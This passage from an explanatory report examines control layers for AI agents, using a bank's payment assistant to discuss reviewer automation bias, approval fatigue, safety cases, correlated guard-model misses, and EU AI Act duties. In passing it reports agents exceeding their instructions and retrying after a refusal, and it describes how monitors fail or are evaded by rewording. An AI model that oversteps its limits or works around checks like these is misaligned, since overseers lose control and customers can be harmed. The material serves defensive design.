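| Correct diagnosis ranked first, as scored by a language model | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
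| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The comparison with clinicians is biased in g-AMIE's favor because the clinicians had no training in this unfamiliar way of working. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the g-AMIE study.

The reviewers' edits, however, made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 21.7% of scenarios and better in at most 6.7%. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the reviewers and the independent raters may have had different clinical settings in mind. The reviewers did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had made up. But because the researchers planted no errors in the drafts, the 93.3% acceptance rate doesn't show how many serious errors the reviewers would have caught.

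### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half could consult unaltered suggestions from ChatGPT-4o on six written cases. The other half could consult suggestions that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

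The physicians with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with some altered suggestions scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model. Half of the altered group's cases also contained no error, so reading a wrong suggestion probably lowered scores by more than the average difference.

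Supporting evidence on the screen can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians answers, with citations, from a system called CORA, and the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had first answered correctly and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, and in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. Still, an employee who sees the new account number quoted from the landlord's letter may feel reassured, although the quotation doesn't show that the letter is genuine.

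Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust.

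Other studies found much smaller effects. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting its error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also on pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. It isn't clear why the radiologists did so much worse, since they could also check the images.

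Review can also work well. According to *For the record*, it reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, although reviewers find omissions harder to spot than mistakes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes hospital pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients in which clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending.

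### Approval fatigue

Users of coding agents may face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. The 97% approval rate alone is little evidence of careless review, because most requests are harmless. A perfect reviewer of the bank's 10,100 alerts would approve 99% of them.

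The same article reports a coding study with 1,053 paid testers in which one permission prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

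Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so an employee trained to review payments may do better than they did. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Findings like these support the argument that human review becomes a formality. Approving is nearly always the right answer, so careful checking rarely seems worthwhile. Refusing may not stop the agent. When one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. The reviewer may then take the blame for decisions she had no real means of judging. Such review might satisfy a legal duty of human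 oversight on paper, but bank examiners may not accept nominal approval.

Many users stop reviewing individual actions. New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes. Some of them may have switched from approving each action to supervising the agent as it works.

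### Keeping review effective

The most direct remedy is to ask people less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code showed 84% fewer approval prompts when commands ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and were approved automatically there. This depends on someone configuring the sandbox correctly. People could also approve a whole plan, which they seem to examine more closely than single commands. The bank's customer could approve "pay $900 to this account each month" once, and the gate would then enforce that recipient and amount.

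Reviewers may also need help deciding which cases deserve attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the ratings of three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which of these signals helped, and a mistaken green light could make a reviewer less careful.

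The bank can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting test cases among the real alerts. The software has to discard each test case whatever the reviewer decides, so that no money moves. If reviewers stop 80 of 100 planted violations, they probably stop between 71% and 87% of all cases of that kind. The test cases have to be as subtle as real fraud, or the measured rate will be too high.

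Planted cases also help the bank interpret its override rate, the share of escalated actions that reviewers refuse. Accurate reviewers of the original alerts would refuse about 0.9%. A rate of 0.1% would mean they miss most violations, while 5% would mean they block hundreds of legitimate actions a day. But the bank doesn't know how many violations there are, so it also needs a second team to recheck a random sample of decisions. It should compare the results by reviewer and by hour of the shift. If reviewers stop fewer planted cases as the day goes on, the bank can shorten their shifts or send them fewer alerts.

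## Testing the layer and arguing that it is safe enough

The bank can use planted cases to measure how often its reviewers stop a bad payment. Before the assistant handles real money, the bank has to combine that figure with what it knows about the gate, the guard model and the network, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It writes this reasoning down in a safety case so that a critic can look for weak steps. The bank states a claim and lists the hazards, the ways the claim could be false. For each hazard, it names the mechanisms that reduce the risk, estimates the share of the risk each one removes, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

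### A safety case for the bank's assistant

The claim has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. For example, the bank might claim that if the assistant proposes up to 100,000 emails a month, it sends on average no more than one a month that breaks the personal-data rule. The bank might also claim that the assistant never makes a transfer above the cap or after the customer has revoked access.

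The claims about emails and transfers need different arguments. The "never" in the transfer claim covers every possible request, and tests can only sample those. The email claim allows a few failures, so test results can support it. If 100 of the month's proposed emails break the rule, as in the earlier example, the claim holds only if the content checks together miss at most 1% of them.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Rests on |
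|---|---|---|
| The gate blocks every transfer that its coded rules forbid | A machine-checked proof about the gate's program, like LeanGuard's | Proof |
| The coded rules express what the bank intends | Cases with known answers, and review by compliance staff | Tests and trust |
| No transfer or email can leave without passing the gate | Attempts to connect from the assistant's machine, and control of passwords | Tests and trust |
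| The running total and the revocation flag are correct and current | Regular comparison with the payment system's ledger | Tests and trust |
| The content checks together miss at most 1% of forbidden emails | Labelled violations, run through all the checks | Tests |
| Next month's violations will resemble the tested ones | The fraud team's judgement | Trust |
| Nobody changes a rule, model or password without retesting | Written procedures and access logs | Trust |

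Only the first step rests on proof and, as with LeanGuard, the proof protects customers only if the next three steps also hold. Each step that rests on trust needs a named person responsible for it and a sign of failure to watch for, such as a mismatch between the running total and the ledger. A vendor's sales figures are not evidence for any of these steps. Ansari's review of governance mechanisms rates whether the technology is in production separately from how much assurance it provides, and the bank should do the same.

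The bank can check some steps earlier than others. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes dividing safety claims by when someone can first verify them. The bank's staff can review the rules before any customer writes in, but the gate can check the running total only when the agent proposes a transfer, and the payment system can confirm the amount only as it pays. A safety case that the bank signs once, before launch, therefore has to include checks that run every day.

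It is easy to credit human review with the wrong benefit. Suppose the content checks miss one of the 100 forbidden emails and the gate escalates the other 99. If reviewers stop 80% of these, they release about 20, so about 21 forbidden emails leave the bank. Reviewers can't reduce the miss rate because they never see the email that the checks missed. They help by releasing legitimate emails that would otherwise be wrongly blocked. To keep its claim true, the bank could let employees correct an escalated email and resubmit it to the gate, but not release it unchanged.

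### How many tests a claim needs

If the checks miss a share p of violations, the chance that they miss none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the layer catches all 300 violations in a test, the bank can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 violations without a miss. If the layer misses one violation, the bank needs roughly 470 for the 1% limit and 4,700 for the 0.1% limit.

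A system must be much better than the target to be likely to pass such a test. Checks with a true miss rate of 0.5% easily satisfy the bank's claim, but they have only a 22% chance of catching all 300 violations. The bank should therefore plan for a larger test that allows some misses.

Real violations are also scarce. At 100 a month, the bank would need two and a half years to collect 3,000, and it would still miss the ones nobody noticed. Staff can write test cases, but 3,000 rewordings of 30 emails are closer to 30 independent tests than to 3,000.

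The test cases also have to resemble those the gate will handle in use. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several gates on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a gate should block. One gate, a set of 174 text patterns from a tool called AgentTrust, missed 6.2% of violations in the collection its developers had used to tune it. It missed 6.1% in a second collection, after they had added rules for gaps that this collection exposed. In a third collection, which covered cloud systems and other areas the rules did not target, it missed 52.9%.

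A perfect score can also be weak evidence when the test is small. In the tuning collection, each of Yang's language-model judges caught every violation that the patterns missed, but there were only 129 violations. The upper bound on the rate of shared misses is therefore 3 ÷ 129, or about 2.3%, which would still allow more than two forbidden emails a month at the bank. The formula also assumes that violations arrive at random, whereas an attacker can keep rewriting an email until one version gets through, so the bank needs people who try to break the assembled system as well.

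### Whether two checks fail on the same cases

Suppose the bank uses two content checks, one that misses 5% of violations and one that misses 10%, and blocks an email if either flags it. If their errors are independent, together they miss 5% × 10% = 0.5%, or one forbidden email every two months. If the weaker check also misses every violation that the better one misses, together they miss 5%, or five emails a month. The bank's claim holds in the first case and fails in the second, although each check's own miss rate is the same in both.

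Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. With miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the two checks' errors, the joint miss rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

For the bank's two checks, the joint miss rate is 0.5% + 6.5% × ρ, so a correlation of only 0.08 raises it above 1%.

Yang measured this overlap for the AgentTrust patterns and four language-model judges. The table shows two of the pairs. A referral to a human counts as a catch.

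| Pair | Miss rates alone | Together, if independent | Together, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a judge | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one of the two judges missed a violation, the other missed it too about half the time. The median correlation across all pairs of judges was 0.43 if a referral counts as a miss, which would give the bank's checks a joint miss rate of about 3.3%. The median correlation between the patterns and a judge was 0.01, which would give a joint miss rate of about 0.6%.

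Using a second judge from another supplier didn't solve the problem. Yang converts each result into the number of independent checks that would miss as much. Pairs of judges in the main test counted as 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks, and an OpenAI judge paired with a DeepSeek judge counted as 1.26. The patterns plus one judge counted as 1.9 to 2.1.

How well a check performs alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. For each possible group of three judges, Yang counted how many of the group's misses a further check would catch. Across the four groups, the pattern layer caught 86 misses and the remaining judge caught 22. Extra patterns for cloud systems cut the pattern layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that the original patterns combined with any three judges had missed.

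These results support combining a coded check with a judge, but they don't prove that the two fail independently. The data were too uncertain to pass the formal test of independence that Yang had planned. On a set of risky scripts from another research team, where every check missed most cases, the failures of the patterns and the judge were only about halfway between full overlap and independence. Yang also didn't test the checks against an attacker who adapted to them, and someone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

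Some of the overlap may arise because certain violations are hard for any model to recognise. Yang estimates that this difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method, and concludes that the data are insufficient to determine the exact share.

Studies of other tasks also find shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, so a gate that blocks whenever any model objects would catch more violations than a vote, but it would also make every false block that any of the fifteen would make. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that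 many of the high-risk errors made by groups of three models were unanimous. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, though the models it tested are now old.

The bank should therefore run every test case through all the checks together and count the cases that every check misses. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the results of seven separately tested safeguards to predict how the full system would perform, they underestimated both its misses and its false refusals. They predicted that it would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

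The count also depends on how the bank treats referrals. One of Yang's judges, GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 violations to a human. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. If reviewers stopped 80% of the violations referred to them, its effective miss rate would be about 3.1%.

### What functional safety asks of a protective function

Engineers in other industries have long had to decide how much to rely on a protective device, such as a system that shuts down an overheating reactor. Their general standard for electronic protection, IEC 61508, deals with physical harm and doesn't apply to a bank's emails, but its reasoning is also useful for control layers. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a band of permitted failure rates that depends on how often the protective function has to act.

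| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

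The bank's content check has to stop 100 violations a month, so the right-hand column applies, even though a 1% miss rate might seem to qualify for level 1. At that rate the check misses about one violation a month, or 0.0014 an hour. If each miss counts as a dangerous failure, this is roughly 140 times the highest rate that level 1 permits. The check can still be useful to the bank, but it is far from what engineers would accept as the main protection against a frequent hazard.

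The bands mainly describe hardware, which breaks at random. Software fails whenever it receives an input that its designers handled wrongly. The standard therefore calls for careful specification, review and testing of software, with stricter methods at higher levels. A guard model's misses resemble design faults because a model that misjudges an email will usually misjudge a near copy of it. But an engineer can't find and correct a faulty line in the model, as she could in the program that adds up transfers.

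Under IEC 61508, the protective function should also be independent of the system it protects, so that a single fault cannot both cause the danger and disable the protection. The bank can run the gate on a separate machine with its own passwords and prevent the assistant from editing the gate's records. Making the guard model's judgement independent is harder, because a letter that deceives the assistant may also deceive the guard model, and Yang's results suggest that using a different supplier's model would not solve this.

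#### A simpler system in reserve

Blocking an action is sometimes not enough, since the customer's rent still has to arrive on time. Runtime assurance, which engineers use in safety-critical control, adds a backup controller. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the pattern, which includes a design called Simplex. A capable controller that nobody has fully verified runs the system, and a trusted monitor checks whether its behaviour stays within safe limits. When the monitor can no longer ensure this, a simpler, trusted controller takes over.

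The bank's simpler controller could be its ordinary payment form, where the customer enters the recipient and amount herself. The software might switch her to the form when the guard model goes offline or the assistant has proposed several forbidden transfers in a row. It has to switch before the assistant's payment goes out and early enough for her to pay on the due date. The form also needs its own limits. Wu and colleagues want designers to specify what such a reduced mode permits and when the system enters it, separately from the decision on any single action.

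#### Whether a classifier can earn credit

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI used inside a protective function, conventional functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to help develop protective functions. The bank's cap is a conventional function around an AI system, while its guard model is AI inside a protective function. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements.

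Its successor, TS 22440, will add requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says in its project notice that existing general standards do not comprehensively cover safety-critical AI systems. Part 1 contains the requirements, and engineers should use it together with the functional safety standards that already apply, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Part 3 contains examples and was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Until the specification is final, the bank has to use its own evidence to justify any credit it claims for a classifier.

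Giving a guard model modest credit in the safety argument seems defensible. If the model misses 5% of a large, varied set of violations that its developers never saw, the bank could reasonably assume a miss rate of 10% for that version of the model and that kind of email. The bank shouldn't multiply this rate by a second model's miss rate without measuring how often both miss the same violations, and it shouldn't rely on a classifier to support a claim that something never happens.

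### What to retest after a change

The evidence in a safety case applies only to the version of the system that was tested. When Yang used Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge, it missed 95 of the 560 violations and falsely flagged 4 of 379 permitted actions. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and falsely flagged 76. The newer model missed more than four times as many violations, so the bank could not assume it was a safe replacement.

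Error rates can also differ when the model's version stays the same. An earlier set of results, which according to Yang's records also came from Sonnet 4.6, had 38 misses and only 6 false flags. The instructions and the way cases were sent to the model had changed between the two runs. A bank that rewrites its judge's prompt or sends it ten emails at a time instead of one therefore needs to measure the error rates again.

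Sometimes the model changes without the customer knowing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was the model name returned with each response. On every call, the bank should compare that name with the version it tested and treat a mismatch like any other failure of the check.

| What changes | What the bank should retest |
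|---|---|
| The assistant's model or prompt | The whole system with the gate active, because the agent will propose different actions and react differently to blocks |
| The guard model, the judge or its prompt | Both error rates, the threshold and the overlap with the other checks |
| The policy | Cases just inside and just outside each changed limit, and all earlier cases with known answers |
| A tool | The rules that mention it, the descriptions of its data, and any route to it that avoids the gate |
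| The harness, gateway or guardrail software | Whether each check still receives its input and whether its verdict still stops the action |

Running the old and new versions on the same cases reveals a change with fewer cases than estimating each version's rate separately. In Yang's comparison of Sonnet 5 with the earlier results for Sonnet 4.6, 72 violations got past only the newer model and 15 got past only the older one. The bank would not need thousands of cases to detect a difference that large.

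Updates to the surrounding software cause a less visible problem. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) documents 18 cases in 11 software projects in which a check kept running but its evidence did not reach the safety decision. In one version of NeMo Guardrails, a detector correctly reported a match, but the toolkit released the text anyway. Nothing connected the match to the blocking step, so a better detector would have made no difference. In 14 of the 18 cases, the gap affected a decision to block, alter or otherwise control something.

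Liao groups the causes into four kinds:

- The information has moved to a part of the message that the check doesn't read.
- The check detects the problem, but its result doesn't trigger the action.
- Two fields describe the same event differently, and the check reads the wrong one.
- The software accepts a new kind of input, such as images, that the check never inspects.

Liao uses what he calls canary contracts to find such gaps. A tester places a harmless marker, such as a fake password, only in the part of the software that has changed, then checks whether the monitor detects it and the right decision follows. After each update, the bank could put an invented account number in an attachment, a tool result and a streamed answer in turn, and check that the gate stops each one. Liao chose cases that he could reproduce reliably, so they don't show how common these gaps are. He also compared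 each faulty version with its repair, which doesn't establish that an update had broken something that used to work.

### Records that allow a decision to be replayed

Suppose a customer complains in June about a payment in March. To find out whether the gate followed its rules, the bank has to run the March decision again with the same inputs, although the cap, the guard model and her balance have since changed. It needs a record of:

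- the exact action, with every amount, recipient and fee
- what the customer had authorised
- the version of every policy that applied
- the facts the gate used, such as the running total and the revocation flag
- the score from any guard model or judge, with the model's version and the threshold
- the time, the decision, the reason and the name of anyone who approved it

The bank has to store the model's score because the model may return a different score the next time, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. Replay with the stored score shows whether the gate's decision was right given that score, but not whether the score was right. The bank can also use these records to test a new policy by running last month's decisions through the new rules to see which ones change, though this doesn't show how the agent would have reacted to the new blocks.

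#### The Execution-Boundary profile

Wu and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, published a specification for such decisions in September 2026. They call it EBL-Core. It describes the point at which a proposed action gains the authority to take effect, and engineers can build it with existing policy engines such as the one behind Cedar. For the bank, it would work as follows:

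1. A trusted component turns the customer's request into a structured record of what she allows, for example up to $900 to her landlord this week.
2. The agent proposes one complete transfer. It can't leave the recipient or the amount for later.
3. The gate compares the transfer with that record and with two policies. The root policy contains limits that no team can weaken, and the operational policy can only add restrictions. The gate also requires valid evidence for each condition, such as a sufficient balance, and denies the transfer if any evidence is missing, expired or contradictory.
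4. The software writes a release contract, which ties the decision to the exact transfer, the policy versions, the evidence and a period of validity. The contract alone can't move money.
5. A separate component issues a grant that works only once. When the agent redeems it, the software checks the conditions again, then uses up the grant and makes the payment as one indivisible step.

This deals with the earlier problem of a policy that changes while a transfer waits for approval. If the bank lowers the cap from $1,000 to $900, the grant for a waiting $700 transfer stops working. The new cap would still permit the transfer, but EBL-Core requires the policy version to be the same as when the grant was issued, so the gate must decide again. The bank repeats some decisions but doesn't have to judge which policy changes are harmless.

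EBL-Core has four levels of conformance. At level 0, a gate returns allow or deny with a consistent reason and fails closed. Level 1 ties the decision to one exact action and to specific policy versions. Level 2 adds the contract and the single-use grant, and is the lowest level at which a developer may claim full conformance. Level 3 requires a separately specified verifier that can check or replay decisions. Developers must also publish their test cases and compare different implementations or software environments.

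Wu and colleagues tested a small program that handles one kind of financial transfer. It returned the expected result in all 34 tests of single decisions and all 15 tests of altered, expired or reused documents. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to redeem one grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, they sent a request to revoke a grant and a request to redeem it at the same time, and no payment followed a revocation.

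After 100 clean trials, a fault could still occur in up to 3% of such races, by the rule for tests without a failure. The design gives a better reason for confidence, because a lock lets only one request at a time change the grant. Testing during development did expose a mistake, when the gate and the separate verifier gave different reasons for rejecting a transfer with an empty recipient field. The same team wrote both, and they share some code, so they could still contain the same error.

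The specification leaves several steps of the bank's safety case open. Wu and colleagues state that conforming to it doesn't establish that the structured request captures what the customer meant, that the evidence is true, or that every payment passes the gate. Their program also kept its grants in memory and made only test payments. It is harder for a real bank to use up the grant and make the payment in one step, because the money may move through another company's network, which the bank's database cannot lock.

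## Law and standards that apply across sectors

No law appears to certify control layers on their own. The European Union's AI Act regulates whole AI systems and places duties on their providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A bank therefore can't comply with the Act just by buying a control layer, although the layer can do much of what several duties require.

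The EU AI Act may treat an AI system that is a "safety component" of a regulated product as a high-risk system in its own right. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a component qualifies if it is meant to perform a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The software qualifies even if its provider describes it only as a way to save energy, because a fault could cause a fire. By the same reasoning, a guard model that decides whether an agent may change the appliance's settings could qualify too. Its provider would then have to meet the general requirements for high-risk systems, since the Act has no separate requirements for gates.

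A policy engine is less likely to qualify as an AI system. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer outputs from its input, and its recitals exclude programs that only follow rules written by people. The program that enforces the bank's cap is therefore probably not an AI system, while the guard model is. The distinction matters little once both are part of the assistant, because the provider is responsible for how the whole system behaves.

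### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

The assistant that pays rent and sends confirmations is probably not high-risk under the Act. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness but not making ordinary payments. If the bank let the assistant assess loan applications, the high-risk rules would apply.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which includes what the provider writes in instructions and sales material. If a bank advertises that its assistant can tell customers whether they qualify for a loan, that claim could make the assistant high-risk even before a customer asks it to do so. If the stated purpose excludes loan assessments, a gate that blocks them would help the bank show that it keeps the assistant to that purpose.

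Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's classification, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026). Splitting the work between several models doesn't change it either if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, because the draft guidelines then treat the models as one system. Some Annex III systems are exempt, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Providers must still register such a system and document their assessment that it is exempt, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* (2026).

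The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. Articles written before July 2026 often give the old dates, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

Since 2 August 2026, newly released systems that interact with people have had to disclose that they are AI, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A wrapper or gateway can insert this notice, even for the rent assistant.

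### Risk management (Article 9)

The provider of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, repeating this process throughout the system's life. Under the Act, removing a risk through design takes priority over controlling it. If the loan assistant never needs to send emails, the provider should remove its email tool. If it does, a gate can control how it uses the tool.

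The gate also produces evidence for the next review, such as a list of blocked actions. It can't identify risks that no rule covers or decide how much risk is acceptable. The draft European standard on this duty, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. Article 9 likewise requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider defines in advance. The bank could use its earlier limit of one forbidden email a month, but the bank itself would have to justify that number.

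The draft standard covers risks to people and excludes risks to the organisation. For example, its assessment covers a check that keeps a borrower's debts private, because privacy is a fundamental right, but not a limit whose only purpose is to reduce the bank's losses.

### Record-keeping (Article 12)

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people recognise dangerous situations and substantial modifications to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. If the layer achieves complete mediation, the gate is a good place to collect this information.

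CEN's draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, explains that traceability under Article 12 requires logs detailed enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The log should therefore include the model name returned with each response.

The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen. If the guard model should have checked an email but never ran, the missing check can be an event. A log written only by the guard model would contain nothing about it, so the harness or gate has to record which checks should have run.

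Providers and deployers must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under the draft standard, if a possible harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For example, a woman might lose a house because the assistant counted another person's debts against her, and discover this 14 months later. Logs kept for only six months would no longer exist. Keeping logs for longer, however, gives the bank more personal data to protect.

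Even a complete log can't show whether the facts in it were true. It would contain the wrong debt figure exactly as the assistant received it, and someone would have to check that figure against the lender's records to find the error.

### Human oversight (Article 14)

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias.

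A control layer can hold a loan decision until an employee has seen it, show her the relevant records, and provide a button that stops the assistant. An automatic block is not human oversight, because no person has reviewed the decision. The layer also can't ensure that the employee has enough time to review the decision or the authority to disagree with it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act makes the deployer responsible for assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

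If a reviewer handled 240 alerts a day, as in the earlier staffing example, even a complete software record of her approvals would be poor evidence of effective oversight. Her results on planted test cases would be better evidence, but the Act doesn't require such cases or set the share of them that a reviewer should catch.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

The Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no numerical threshold, but the provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used to measure this.

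A control layer makes that declaration harder to interpret. Suppose the assistant assesses 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 wrong. A checker holds back 60 of the wrong assessments and 90 of the 900 correct ones. The bank then releases 850 assessments, of which 40 are wrong. Accuracy among released assessments rises from 90% to about 95.3%, but employees have to handle the other 150. The provider should declare both the accuracy and the share held back, because otherwise it could raise the accuracy by holding back difficult cases.

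The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. A gate that blocks actions when it fails and a manual application form could both be part of such plans. The layer can also help with cybersecurity by filtering malicious input and keeping passwords away from the agent. But attackers can exploit the layer itself, as in the thefts through LiteLLM, so the provider should secure it too.

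### When a new layer makes the bank a provider

A bank that develops its own loan assistant is the provider. If it buys a finished one, it is normally the deployer, with fewer duties. Under Article 25, it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A change is a "substantial modification" if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance, or if it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

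| What the bank does | Its likely role |
|---|---|
| Uses a purchased loan assistant as instructed | Deployer |
| Turns on an optional gate that the supplier's assessment covered | Deployer |
| Puts its own name on the assistant | Provider |
| Replaces the supplier's guard model with one the assessment did not cover | Provider, if the change affects compliance |
| Lets a purchased rent assistant assess loan applications | Provider |

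Even adding a stricter check can affect compliance. For example, a new guard model might block more applications from people who write in a second language. The safest course is to ask the supplier in advance which layers and settings its assessment covers, and to test whether any other change is a substantial modification.

If the bank becomes the provider, the original supplier must generally give it the information and technical access it needs, unless the supplier clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A company that sells a component for a high-risk system, such as a guard model, must agree in writing with the provider on the information and assistance it will give. Publishers of free, open-source components are generally exempt, so a bank that builds its gate with an open-source toolkit should expect to do more of the testing and documentation itself.

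According to Mondaq, high-risk systems already in service when the new rules begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A bank with an old loan assistant might therefore avoid adding a gate in 2028 if the redesign could bring the whole system under the rules. It would do better to add the gate before December 2027 and prepare the evidence anyway.

### Where the European standards stand

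European standards turn the Act's broad duties into more specific requirements. The standards are voluntary, but the Commission can give one legal effect by citing it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities have to disprove compliance, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, lists EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard published so far for the EU AI Act. The standard, formerly the draft prEN 18286, contains requirements for a provider's quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that the European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it.

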